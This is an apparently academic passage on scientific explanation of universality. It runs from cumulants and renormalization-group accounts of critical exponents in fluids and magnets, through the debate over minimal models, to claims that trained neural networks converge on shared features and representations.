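Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a probability distribution. The first is the mean, the second is the variance, the third measures lopsidedness, and the fourth compares the weight of the tails with that of a normal distribution, or bell curve. The *n*th cumulant, κₙ, is the coefficient of *t*ⁿ/*n*! in the logarithm of the average of *e*^(*tX*). For independent variables, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so the logarithms add, and so do the cumulants. Dividing a variable by √2 divides its *n*th cumulant by 2^(*n*/2).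 One step therefore gives

κₙ′ = 2 × 2^(−*n*/2) × κₙ = 2^(1−*n*/2) κₙ.

For *n* = 2 the factor is 1, so the variance stays the same. For *n* = 3 it is about 0.71, and for *n* = 4 it is 1/2. Higher cumulants shrink even faster. After ten steps, the third cumulant is 1/32 of its original value and the fourth is 1/1,024. At the fixed point every cumulant beyond the second is zero, which is true only of the normal distribution.

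Two very different starting points show how this works. One is a fair coin that scores +1 or −1. The other is the time in minutes until the next click of a Geiger counter that clicks once a minute on average. This time has an exponential distribution, and we subtract one minute to make the mean zero. Both have a variance of 1. For the coin, the logarithm of the moment generating function is log cosh *t* = *t*²/2 − *t*⁴/12 + …, so the third cumulant is 0 and the fourth is −2. For the waiting time, it is −*t* − log(1 − *t*) = *t*²/2 + *t*³/3 + *t*⁴/4 + …, so the third cumulant is 2 and the fourth is 6.

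| Steps | Copies added | Coin, third | Coin, fourth | Waiting time, third | Waiting time, fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1.41 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.06 | 0.006 |

At the start, the coin's value can never be more than two standard deviations above its mean, while the waiting time has a 5.0 percent chance of being that far above its own. After ten steps, the chances are 2.1 percent for the coin and 2.4 percent for the waiting time, close to the 2.3 percent for a normal distribution.

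The calculation answers the class question of why sums of such different variables have nearly the same distribution. The factor 2^(1−*n*/2) is the same for coins and Geiger counters, so the differences shrink whatever their initial size. The calculation doesn't explain why a particular run of 1,024 tosses came to +40, which is a system question. It also doesn't explain why the waiting times are still slightly lopsided after ten steps, which is due to their initial third cumulant.

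The first cumulant, the mean, is the relevant one because each step multiplies it by √2. A variable with a mean of 0.01 has a mean of 0.32 after ten steps and keeps moving away from the fixed point. Setting the mean to exactly zero is like setting a fluid to its critical temperature. The Cauchy distribution is outside the class because its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. The average of two independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as either one alone, so the Cauchy distribution is a fixed point of a different step, which divides the sum by 2 instead of √2.

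The copies in the analogy are independent, but neighboring blocks in a fluid near its critical point are strongly correlated. Because of these correlations, the fixed point for fluids is not a normal distribution, and nobody can derive β = 0.326 in a few lines of algebra.

### Whether the flow applies to real fluids

Anyone can write down the starting point for the coin or the waiting time and follow it, but nobody can do that for water. Franklin holds that converging paths explain nothing about real systems until someone shows that the paths belong to those systems. He thinks one version of the renormalization group meets this requirement and another does not.

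Franklin rejects the version that uses the real-space method, which groups spins on a grid into blocks. This method starts from the Ising model, which physicists designed to represent magnets. It can show that some details of the model don't affect its exponents. Kadanoff, for example, argued that the exponents stay the same when spins interact with their next-nearest neighbors as well as their nearest ones. But that argument covers only a range of magnets, and Franklin wants a similar one that leads from a magnet to a fluid. He says that assuming the Ising model also represents fluids would be assuming universality.

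The obvious reply is that one can translate the model of the magnet into a model of a fluid. Suppose space is divided into cells, and ρ is 1 if a cell contains a molecule and 0 if it is empty. Then σ = 2ρ − 1 is either +1 or −1, and the energy of this "lattice gas" has exactly the same form as the Ising model's. Franklin accepts the mathematics but points out that real molecules have much more freedom than filled and empty cells do. The translation also doesn't use the renormalization group, and it doesn't extend to members of other classes.

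He prefers the field-theoretic method. It replaces the spins with a smooth field φ(*x*), the value of the order parameter averaged over a small region around the point *x*. The Landau–Ginzburg–Wilson Hamiltonian contains a term for how sharply φ varies, a term in φ² and a term in φ⁴. Other systems may need further terms, in φ⁶, φ⁸ and so on. In three dimensions, a first estimate is that the term in φᵖ grows or shrinks with the exponent 3 − *p*/2. By this estimate, φ² and φ⁴ are relevant, while φ⁸ and higher terms are irrelevant. The exponent for φ⁶ is zero, but further calculation indicates that φ⁶ is irrelevant too. So all three-dimensional systems that can be described by a single-number field with only even powers should have the same critical exponents, whatever their higher terms are.

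Batterman replies that this method takes for granted what it should explain. The field describes regions many molecules wide, so the differences between molecules are already gone when the calculation begins. Physicists also leave out the odd powers of φ to give the formula the right symmetry. In his view, someone first has to show that such a formula can describe systems as different as xenon and a magnet, and real-space arguments do this, at least in principle.

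Water partly supports this objection. In an Ising magnet with no outside field, reversing every spin leaves the energy the same, so odd powers cannot occur. Exchanging liquid for vapor changes water's energy, so an accurate formula for water would include odd powers. Chester and colleagues note that because helium's symmetry is exact, it has a line of critical points at different pressures, while water, which lacks an exact symmetry, has only one.

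But the field-theoretic method can handle the odd powers of φ. Measuring φ from a suitably chosen density removes the φ³ term, and calculations near the fixed point show that the φ⁵ terms are irrelevant. Near its critical point, water gains a symmetry that its molecules lack. The method derives this symmetry, so Batterman's charge that it simply assumes universality seems too strong.

He has a stronger case about the step from molecules to the field. Franklin admits that for most systems nobody knows how to write down the irrelevant terms that distinguish one member of a class from another. Franklin's evidence that such terms could represent real differences comes from crossover, in which a system seems to belong to one class and then, closer to the critical temperature, behaves like another. For example, if a magnet's atoms can point in any direction but slightly prefer one axis, physicists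 can represent the preference by an extra term and correctly predict that the magnet will end up behaving like an Ising magnet. But that term is relevant, and Franklin needs irrelevant ones, so this support is indirect. The case that the flow applies to water rests partly on the calculation and partly on the finding that fluids have the predicted exponents.

### Whether the explanation needs infinite systems

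Only a system with an infinite correlation length reaches the fixed point, because repeated steps shrink any finite length to nothing. A vessel of water is finite, so every correlation length in it is finite too. Batterman concludes that physicists need infinite systems to locate the fixed point. He adds that real systems start out close to the infinite ones, so the flow near the fixed point explains their behavior too. If he is right, the explanation depends on something that doesn't exist, which would be a problem for accounts such as Hempel's that require the explanans to be true.

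Wu argues that reaching the fixed point doesn't explain why the systems agree. Physicists obtain ν from the rate at which ε grows under the steps, but ε stays at zero in a system exactly at its critical temperature. They therefore have to study systems slightly off the critical temperature, which pass near the fixed point without reaching it. Experimenters also work with systems slightly off the critical temperature. According to Chester and colleagues, gravity keeps most experiments on Earth from getting closer to it than about one part in ten thousand, and even the helium experiment in orbit stopped at about five parts in a billion.

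Wu uses an analogy from the physicists Kenneth Wilson and John Kogut to show what happens to such systems. The analogy describes a ball rolling on a landscape with a ridge, which represents systems exactly at their critical points, and a saddle point on that ridge, which represents the fixed point. A ball on the ridge rolls along it to the saddle and stops there. A ball released slightly to one side follows the ridge almost to the saddle, slows down on the nearly flat ground, and then rolls off into the valley. The closer to the ridge it starts, the longer it stays near the saddle.

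Wu makes this precise by defining a neighborhood around the fixed point where linearizing gives accurate exponents. Roughly, a physical system belongs to the universality class if, for any such neighborhood and any number *n*, all versions of the system close enough to the critical temperature spend at least *n* steps in a row inside it. Wu then proves that this definition gives the same classes as the usual one, in which the critical system converges to the fixed point.

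The proof depends on four conditions. One is that a system can start close enough to criticality that a step leaves it as near as one likes to the critical system. Wu bases this on results for the Ising model and concedes that nobody has shown it to hold generally. Another is that systems that start closer to criticality stay closer, which is plausible but also unproved. There is also no agreed way to measure distances between Hamiltonians. So the theorem shows that infinite systems are unnecessary if the space of Hamiltonians is as well behaved as physicists usually suppose.

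A model slightly off its critical temperature has a finite correlation length but may still contain infinitely many spins. Wu's argument is mainly about the finite correlation length, not the finite number of molecules in a real sample. For ordinary fluids, some arithmetic suggests that the finite number of molecules causes no trouble. With blocks two molecules wide, each step multiplies ε by about 3. A fluid that starts one part in ten thousand from its critical temperature can go through about eight steps before ε is no longer small. By then the slowest of the irrelevant differences has shrunk to about a hundredth of its original size. A cubic centimeter of water at its critical density is about 20 million molecules wide, which allows about 24 steps before only one block remains, so the differences become small long before the sample's edges matter.

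Batterman's strongest remaining objection is that nobody could define Wu's neighborhood without first knowing where the fixed point is, and that finding it requires an infinite system. Wu answers that one could approach the point through a sequence of finite systems increasingly close to criticality, or choose the neighborhood by checking which Hamiltonians give the exponents that experimenters measure. The second suggestion is less attractive because it uses the measured exponents to set up an explanation of why systems share them. The first avoids this problem but relies on the same unproved conditions as the theorem.

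In *Universality Reduced*, Franklin reaches a similar conclusion from the physics of the fluid. The mathematics assumes that the system looks the same at every scale. A real fluid looks nearly the same only at scales between the size of a molecule and the size of the vessel, which limit the size of its droplets. The reasons for this involve only latent heat and compressibility, so Franklin treats the infinite limit as an approximation that makes the equations easier to solve. The power laws predict what happens as the temperature approaches the critical value, and a finite sample can follow them very closely until the correlation length ξ is about as large as the vessel.

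## Shared features and irrelevant differences as rival answers

Physicists use the renormalization group to show that the exponents describing a system's behavior near its critical point depend on the system's dimension and the symmetry of its order parameter, but not on its molecules. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts explains why water and carbon dioxide have the same exponent β. Some say the explanation is what the two fluids have in common, while others say it is a demonstration that their differences don't matter.

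The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger takes the first view, the common-features account. In a passage that Batterman quotes, he calls renormalization group explanations "quite intuitive" because they work "by referring to features that those physical systems have in common." Marc Lange similarly thinks that a very simple model helps explain a real system because the two share certain features, so that the model represents the system accurately enough.

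Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, defend the second view. A minimal model reproduces the behavior of a class of systems but barely resembles the real systems in that class. They argue that such a model can be explanatory because physicists can show that the details distinguishing members of the class, including the model, make no difference to the behavior they share. Reutlinger, in *Why Is There Universal Macro-Behavior?*, agrees with Batterman that renormalization group explanations are not causal, but denies that leaving out causal details is what makes them non-causal.

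The debate is partly about when a toy model explains anything and partly about what a complete explanation of why many systems share a behavior must contain. The two issues are easy to confuse because Batterman and Rice use the same example to discuss both.

### A toy fluid and three demands

Their example is the lattice gas automaton, a set of particles hopping on a hexagonal grid. Each particle sits at a point with six neighbors, has one of six directions of motion, and moves one step in that direction at every tick of a clock. If particles meet and their momenta add to zero, as in a head-on collision, they turn by 60 degrees. Averaging over large patches of the grid gives a density and a momentum for each patch. Povich (2016) writes in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* that thousands of particles treated this way move very much like a real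 fluid.

Water molecules, by contrast, travel at many speeds and in every direction, and they attract one another without touching. Yet in 1989 Leo Kadanoff and two colleagues reported that the toy reproduces the parabolic profile of a fluid flowing smoothly through a pipe. The real fluid's profile follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. In the simplest case, a fluid moves steadily between two flat walls a distance *W* apart. Let *u* be its speed at a distance *y* from one wall, μ its viscosity, and *G* the push on each unit of volume. The push and the viscous drag balance, so

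μ*u*″ = −*G*.

The fluid sticks to the walls, so *u* is zero at *y* = 0 and at *y* = *W*. The solution is *u* = *Gy*(*W* − *y*)/(2μ), which is greatest in the middle. Dividing by that greatest speed gives

*u*/*u*ₘₐₓ = 4(*y*/*W*)(1 − *y*/*W*).

Halfway between a wall and the middle, the fluid therefore moves at three-quarters of its top speed. Honey is thousands of times more viscous than water and flows thousands of times more slowly under the same push, but its velocity profile has the same shape because viscosity no longer appears in the last formula.

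This explains why fluids that obey the Navier–Stokes equations share the same profile. A harder class question is why fluids with such different molecules obey those equations at all, and why the toy comes close to doing so. Batterman and Rice mention three features that the toy and real fluids share: locality (only nearby particles influence a given particle), conservation (the number of particles and their total momentum stay the same), and symmetry (the fluid behaves the same way in all directions).

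A supporter of the common-features account might stop there. Batterman and Rice say that a satisfactory explanation must also meet three demands:

1. Explain why the shared features are necessary for the behavior.
2. Explain why the remaining details are irrelevant to it.
3. Explain why such different systems have those features in common.

They think the renormalization group can meet all three demands. Its steps eliminate irrelevant details, which is supposed to meet the second. The shared features then emerge as what they call a "by-product" of working out which systems reach the same fixed point, which is supposed to meet the other two.

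Povich objects that the method shows that the details are irrelevant and that the systems share certain features, but not why. It explains nothing to say that the details are irrelevant because the behavior is the same whatever they are. He compares this to the cerebellum, a part of the brain with more neurons than the cerebral cortex, which nevertheless seems to play no role in consciousness. One can know that it is irrelevant without knowing why. He admits in a footnote that the distinction looks blurry for the lattice gas.

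Calculations about the lattice gas do provide reasons. Its flow doesn't depend on whether the channel runs along a line of the grid or at an angle to it, even though the particles have only six directions. The flow of a similar model on a square grid, with four directions, does depend on the channel's angle, even though that model also conserves particles and momentum. To see why, let θ be the angle between a particle's direction and any chosen line through a grid point. The averaged equations involve two sums over the possible directions.

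| Grid and line | Sum of cos²θ | Sum of cos⁴θ |
|---|---|---|
| Square, along a grid line | 2 | 2 |
| Square, at 45° to it | 2 | 1 |
| Hexagonal, along a grid line | 3 | 9/4 |
| Hexagonal, at 30° to it | 3 | 9/4 |

The pressure of a fluid at rest depends on the first sum, so it is the same in all directions on either grid. Viscosity and the way a current carries its own momentum depend on the second sum. On the square grid, that sum is twice as large along a grid line as along a diagonal. On the hexagonal grid, it is 9/4 at every angle, including those not in the table, so it doesn't vary with angle, just as it wouldn't with infinitely many directions.

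Conservation also matters because collisions quickly even out anything they don't conserve, such as the share of particles moving in a particular direction. Momentum, which they do conserve, can even out only by passing from one patch of fluid to the next, and spreading ten times as far takes about a hundred times as long. Over long distances and times, therefore, only the conserved quantities are left to describe.

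Povich's complaint seems too strong against these calculations, which meet much of the first demand and, for some of the details, meet the second. It would be fair against someone who had only run the toy model on several grids and noted which ones worked.

He is right about the third. The calculation assumes that a fluid behaves the same in all directions and does not explain why water does. Povich contrasts water with liquid crystals, whose molecules are often rod-shaped and tend to line up. This gives the material a preferred direction, so physicists have to add terms to the Navier–Stokes equations. Explaining why water has the symmetry and a liquid crystal lacks it requires studying their molecules.

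### Lange's three objections

Lange first argues in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2015) that Batterman and Rice cannot explain why the toy model explains water's parabola and not the other way around. If it does so because both belong to one universality class, then water should explain the model's parabola for the same reason. But scientists do not explain a simple model's behavior by pointing to a messy real system.

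McKenna replies in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* that Lange has misunderstood what Batterman and Rice want to explain. In the terms used here, McKenna thinks Lange mistakes their class question for a system question. Someone who asks why the water in this pipe has a parabolic profile might expect the toy to be the explanans. But Batterman and Rice ask why fluids with different molecules all have that profile. For that question, the toy is just another member of *K*, and the explanans is the demonstration that it and the real fluids belong to the same class.

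The reply works, but Batterman and Rice are partly responsible for the misunderstanding, because they describe the models themselves as explanatory. On McKenna's reading, a minimal model explains nothing on its own. Lange could also have answered his own objection, since on a common-features account the toy model's parabola and water's both depend on conservation and symmetry, and neither depends on the other. Similarly, two thermometers in a room agree because both respond to the room's temperature, and neither reading explains the other.

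Lange's second objection is that belonging to a universality class is itself a common feature. Every system in the class flows to the same fixed point. If this shared feature explains why the systems behave alike, Batterman and Rice have a common-features account after all.

McKenna grants that one may call flowing to the same fixed point a common feature. But Batterman and Rice reject theories on which a model explains because it accurately represents the relevant features of its target. One can know that a toy model and a fluid flow to the same fixed point without knowing which features of the fluid the model has to get right. McKenna adds that citing the fixed point would explain little without an account of the procedure that leads there.

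This keeps the two theories of models apart, but it gives Lange most of what he wanted on the class question, since something that all the members share is now part of the explanation. He gains little from this, however, because knowing that two fluids flow to the same fixed point doesn't explain much until one also knows something about how they get there.

Batterman similarly concedes that a passage from Michael Fisher, cited by Lange, sounds like a common-features account. Fisher compares a good theoretical model to a political cartoon, which captures a face in a few strokes by emphasizing its most important features. Batterman then asks why *those* features are the important ones, and says that without an answer there is neither an explanation of the shared behavior nor a justification for using the model.

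Water and carbon dioxide share many features besides dimension and symmetry. Both contain oxygen, for instance, which has nothing to do with their having the same β. Xenon has the same β without containing oxygen, which rules out oxygen as the explanation, but every fluid in the class is made of atoms and has mass, so comparing the fluids can't rule out those features. The renormalization group adds what a list of shared features lacks, a way to tell which ones matter, because it shows that a change of dimension or symmetry can lead to a different fixed point and that the effects of most other changes fade.

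The third objection is that an explanation need not explain its own premises. Lange says that an explanation of a fluid's behavior that cites a symmetry is not "void or incomplete" just because it leaves open why the symmetry holds. Povich, who reached the same objection independently, points out that nearly every explanation relies on something that could itself be explained. If that were a fault, the regress would be endless, and Batterman and Rice do not say why it should stop with their three demands.

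McKenna answers that unless the demands are met, nobody can use the toy model to explain any real fluid, because the resemblance might be "a helpful coincidence of mathematical detail." That possibility is a good reason for caution, but McKenna confuses grounds for trusting a model with an explanation of why fluids agree. An engineer could gain confidence in the lattice gas by comparing it with hundreds of measured flows, but those comparisons would not explain the agreement. The engineer would also not need to know why water behaves alike in all directions, only that it does.

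In his own, more precise reply, Batterman says that an explanation of universality must cover why the behavior near a critical point stays the same when the microscopic details change, and why the classes depend on dimension and symmetry. He illustrates the first with a number λ that physicists can raise gradually from 0 to 1, turning the formula for one material's energy into the formula for another's, perhaps nickel's into iron's, without changing the exponents.

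Neither requirement is to explain why a given system has its dimension or symmetry, and Lange's objection affects neither. Explaining why fluids share β includes explaining why symmetry matters to β, but usually not where a symmetry came from. Batterman does not always keep to this distinction. He later returns to the third demand when he complains that the field-theoretic method cannot explain why systems in a class have their dimension and symmetry in common.

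### Whether the shared features have to be sufficient

Povich's alternative is a common-features account that doesn't require the features to be causes. On his account, a model explains by representing all and only the features on which the behavior depends. Someone who knows these features can say what would have happened if they had been different. He sees the renormalization group as a way of discovering the features and proving that they are relevant, and thinks it adds no explanatory power of its own.

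He supports this with the example of apples, tomatoes and bowling balls, which all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. We can explain this without working out why color is irrelevant to rolling, or why fruit and bowling balls are both round. The second question may have no good answer. Povich also quotes earlier remarks by Batterman that seem to describe a common-features explanation of pain. Batterman wrote that if physicists discovered that only two physical parameters matter for pain in humans, reptiles and Martians, and that all the other differences between their bodies are irrelevant, we would have our explanation of how such different creatures can all feel pain.

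But color is an easy case, because nobody expects it to affect rolling. Mass is less obvious. A bowling ball may weigh fifty times as much as a tomato, and someone might reasonably expect it to roll faster. A ball of mass *m* and radius *r* that rolls without slipping down a slope at an angle φ has the acceleration

*a* = *g* sin φ/(1 + *I*/(*mr*²)),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *I*, the moment of inertia, measures how hard it is to make the ball spin. For a solid ball of uniform material, *I* = (2/5)*mr*², so *a* = (5/7)*g* sin φ. Mass and radius have canceled. On a slope of 10 degrees, every such ball accelerates at about 1.2 meters per second squared. For a thin hollow ball, *I* = (2/3)*mr*², and the acceleration is only about 1.0. If *F* is the acceleration, being spherical is not enough, and the shared feature has to include how the mass is distributed.

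The derivation shows that two requirements in this debate are equivalent. The common-features account requires showing that the shared features are sufficient for the behavior, while Batterman and Rice require showing that the remaining details are irrelevant. If being a uniform solid ball is sufficient for the acceleration, then mass, radius and color make no difference among such balls. Franklin therefore treats the two demonstrations as alternative answers to his common question.

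If so, Povich is wrong to regard the derivation as only a tool. Telling someone who does not know the mechanics that the balls are all solid spheres does not explain why a heavy one keeps pace with a light one. Likewise, nothing about β follows just from the fact that two fluids are three-dimensional and have order parameters of the same kind. In Hempel's terms, the explanandum has to follow from the explanans, and in this case the renormalization group connects the two.

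Batterman and Rice's first demand, to explain why the shared features are *necessary*, is too strong. Being spherical isn't necessary for rolling, since cylinders roll too. An explanation needs only some reason to think that each feature it lists makes a difference, which rules out features like containing oxygen. Comparing square and hexagonal grids gives a reason to think that symmetry makes a difference.

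Rice's *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* (2022) challenges the idea that the shared features have to be sufficient. The paper is about active matter, which consists of units, such as bacteria, fish and birds, that turn stored energy into motion. Physicists often study it with a model that Tamás Vicsek and colleagues proposed in 1995, in which every particle moves at the same constant speed. At each step, a particle takes the average direction of the particles within a fixed distance of it, plus a random error. Nearly all the particles end up moving the same way if they are crowded and the errors are small, but their directions stay random if the errors are large. Vicsek's team found much the same behavior when they varied the speed over a hundredfold range.

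Rice stresses that a feature can matter in one system without mattering to the pattern that many systems share. A fish that lost the use of its tail would drop out of the school, but tails are irrelevant to why fish, bacteria and birds all move in groups. This captures the difference between a system question and a class question well. Rice also argues, against Strevens, that one often can't find the features that explain a pattern by describing the explanations of single systems more abstractly. One system may show the pattern because of one pair of features and a second system because of another pair, while the explanation of the pattern cites features in neither pair.

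The active matter example doesn't support this very well. Rice lists self-propulsion and alignment with neighbors among the essential features. A starling lines up with the birds it sees, and some rod-shaped bacteria line up by bumping into each other. "Alignment with neighbors" seems to describe both processes in just the kind of abstract terms Strevens has in mind.

In a note, Rice makes the better point that features can be essential without being sufficient. A system's dimension and symmetry don't by themselves make it undergo a phase transition. A block of wood, for example, is three-dimensional but has no critical point. Each system also needs something that produces the transition, and this may vary from system to system.

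Whether that is a problem for the common-features account depends on how one defines *K*. If *K* includes only systems near a critical point, each member already has whatever produces its transition. Dimension, symmetry and short-range forces are then enough to determine the value of β, though why water has a critical point is a separate question.

The features that Batterman and Rice list for fluids need a similar restriction. In ketchup, only nearby particles influence one another, momentum is conserved, and no direction is special. But because ketchup can support a small stress indefinitely without flowing, the middle moves through a pipe as a solid plug, and the velocity profile there is flat instead of parabolic. So the three features are sufficient only if *K* is limited to fluids in which such stresses quickly die away.

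The lattice gas itself is another exception. It has all three features, but its grid defines one state of rest, while water behaves the same at rest and in steady motion. As a result, when the grid is nearly empty, a current in the lattice gas carries its momentum along at only about half the proper speed. Physicists can correct for this by rescaling time. The faulty term is zero in steady flow straight down a channel, so the error doesn't affect the parabola and wouldn't show up in tests limited to straight channels.

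Deciding which systems belong to *K* can be difficult even when two models have similar exponents. Rice gives an example from sandpile models, in which grains drop one at a time onto a grid and set off avalanches of every size. In 1991 S. S. Manna built a version in which grains topple in random directions, and believed it belonged to the same universality class as the original. Other physicists later compared more exponents and put it in a different class.

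In the 1995 simulations of the Vicsek model, the transition to group motion appeared gradual, with an exponent of about 0.45. Much larger simulations later showed that order appears abruptly, in dense bands that move through the system, so the early exponent does not describe a true critical point. The case that starlings, bacteria and the model form a universality class is therefore much less certain than the case for water and carbon dioxide.

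### When the shared features need explaining too

The third demand, to explain why different systems share certain features, usually raises a new class question, with the shared feature in place of *F*. Someone can use Euler's formula to explain why steel and pine struts buckle alike without knowing why both materials resist bending in proportion to curvature. In Povich's example, the new question may not have an interesting answer. Apples are round because of how they grow and bowling balls because a manufacturer made them that way, and neither fact would improve the explanation of why they roll alike.

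Sometimes, however, the shared feature is so close to *F* that citing it explains very little. Rice's list for active matter includes "spontaneous symmetry breaking to polar order," which means that the individuals come to move in a common direction that nothing favored beforehand. This is nearly a definition of the group motion to be explained. An answer must also explain how alignment between neighbors can spread through a whole flock despite the random errors.

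The third demand also belongs to the class question when the process that removes the differences produces the shared feature. For example, water shares a symmetry with an Ising magnet, but acquires it only near its critical point. Explaining why the two have the same β therefore requires explaining how water comes to have the symmetry, but not why water and the magnet are both three-dimensional.

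## What claims of agreement among trained networks assert

Researchers who compare trained neural networks borrow the word "universality" from physics and use it for at least three kinds of claim. Suppose a convolutional network and a transformer both label a husky in snow "wolf". The first kind of claim is only that both networks do this. The second is a set of separate analyses, tracing how snow raises the score for "wolf" in each network. The third is a reason for the agreement, for instance that nearly every wolf in the training photographs stood in snow, and that any network trained to make fewer errors on such photographs will learn to use the snow.

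Reporting only that trained networks agree answers neither the system question nor the class question. The report leaves out how the transformer gets from the picture to the label, which an answer to the system question would need. The agreement is what an answer to the class question has to explain, so repeating it is not an answer.

A follower of Hempel might object that the transformer's label follows from a generalization (all networks trained on these photographs call snowy huskies wolves) and the fact that the transformer is one of those networks. The argument is valid, but it explains the label only if the generalization is a law, and a few networks that happen to agree don't show that it is. A report of agreement can still help a researcher narrow down the cause. If a dozen unrelated networks make the same mistake, the cause is probably not a quirk of one network's starting weights.

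A collection of explanations, one for each system, shows why each has the behavior. Whether it also includes a reason common to all of them depends on the case, as it did with the buckling struts and the children who had learned to read in different ways.

### Features and circuits that recur

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the inner parts of a trained network do. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits form in many different vision networks. A feature is something in the input that the network's inner activity tracks, such as a curve or a car window. A circuit is a set of weighted connections that computes one feature from others, for example a car from windows, wheels and a car body. Their evidence was a few low-level features, including curves, found in several architectures, and they left open whether these were typical.

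*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that at least some families of neurons recurred across architectures, and that the same circuits seemed to implement them. If this held everywhere, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". Mendeleev published his periodic table in 1869, and chemists used it to predict undiscovered elements. But it remained unclear why elements in the same column behave alike until physicists worked out how electrons are arranged in atoms, about half a century later. A periodic table of features could likewise help researchers predict what they will find in other networks without explaining why the networks share those features.

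Work on language models has mostly produced collections of individual findings. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists several. One study followed the circuit for indirect object identification, a task where the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It tracked this circuit through training in the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes, and found that the algorithm stayed the same while the components that carried it out changed. Another study found matching circuits for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish, but both were inside one model, so it doesn't show agreement among networks.

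The amount of agreement also depends on what counts as the same part. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons recur in copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starts. Other researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list, and found highly similar features across architectures and sizes. These results are compatible because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and two networks can divide the same features among their neurons differently. Asking why these networks have the same neurons therefore presupposes something mostly false, though they may have the same features.

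Bereska and Gavves (2024) make an even weaker claim in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Under their "weak universality", networks follow common principles when they learn a task, but the features and circuits that implement those principles can vary with the seed and the architecture. This predicts that there is a reason for agreement without specifying the reason. Until someone states the principles, it is hard to say what would count against the claim.

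*What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two models that process computer code. The same concepts get their own circuitry in both models, but the layers that process those concepts differ, and so does the way the circuits build up. The paper calls the choice of concepts "task-determined", which it defines as constant across the two models, and the rest "model-determined", which it defines as varying between them. These definitions don't identify causes, though the terms suggest them. The paper also cautions that its design can't show whether the differences come from the training text, the architecture or the starting weights. By the same reasoning, the design can't show that the task alone produced the agreement, since the models may have other things in common.

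### Representations that grow more alike

The best-known claim about representations is that networks trained on different data, even pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). The name alludes to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things, and the pictures and text correspond to those shadows.

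What they measured is much narrower. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, so one can work out which inputs lie closest together. If N_A(*i*) and N_B(*i*) are the *k* nearest neighbors of input *i* in networks A and B, the mutual nearest-neighbor score is the average over all inputs of

|N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*.

Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model by giving the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model their captions. With 1,024 pairs and *k* = 10, two unrelated models would score 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

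The language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. But the agreement score reached only 0.16, so even well-matched models shared fewer than two neighbors out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did.

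Each rainbow has its pattern of bands by itself, whereas a network has a similarity score only in relation to another network. The score measures how closely two arrangements match and doesn't describe either one. In Bhogal's terms, it gives the matching proposition without the particular ones. So no system question corresponds directly to the score. A question about one network has to ask why that network puts, say, huskies near wolves, and the score doesn't show whether it does.

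Huh and colleagues then suggest three reasons for the trend:

- Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, so networks trained on more tasks have fewer options.
- Larger networks can get closer to the best representation.
- Networks favor simple solutions, and larger ones favor them more strongly.

All three explanations predict a rising score, so we can't use it to decide among them. Each also needs a further assumption. A representation that suits ten tasks must suit any five of them, so adding tasks can only reduce the options. But the remaining options aren't necessarily more alike. For example, only two whole numbers from −10 to 10 have a square of 100, and they are the two furthest apart. Similarly, larger networks will converge only if there is one best representation, or one simplest solution, up to differences that the score ignores. Separately from the measurements,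 Huh and colleagues try to explain convergence by deriving it for an idealized world in which pictures and text carry the same information.

### How the explanandum changes with the measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One such score is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the networks' complete tables of similarities between inputs. If the activity in both networks is random noise, with *d* independent numbers for each of *n* inputs, linear CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 out of a maximum of 1 when *d* is 1,024, and 0.89 when *d* is 8,192, the width of the largest models in the comparison.

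Deeper networks are also more likely to reach a high similarity score by chance. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and keep the highest score. Two networks of 12 layers have 144 pairs, while networks of 40 and 80 layers have 3,200.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, compute the highest score over all pairs of layers, and repeat this many times. The score that only 5 percent of the shuffles exceed, τ, becomes the new zero:

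calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the result is negative. An observed 0.6 with a τ of 0.5 thus becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, linear CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterward the correlation was 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbor score it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on local neighborhoods ("who is near whom") and not on an overall geometry. If they are right, there is little increase with scale in the similarity of overall geometry to explain, and the increase in the raw scores came partly from how they are calculated. The convergence of neighborhoods still needs explaining, and the researchers say they don't know why only neighborhoods converge.

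Seven months later, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, pointed out that the two scores differ both in scale and in whether they use distances. The nearest-neighbor score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. To separate these differences, they used a global score that ignores distances. It counts the links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. This score also rose with model size after calibration, and across the 204 pairs its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbor score was 0.968.

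The tree includes every input's link to its nearest neighbor. At most two inputs can share one of these links, so at least half of the links in any such tree join nearest neighbors. A score based on the tree is therefore necessarily partly local, which makes the result less independent than it looks.

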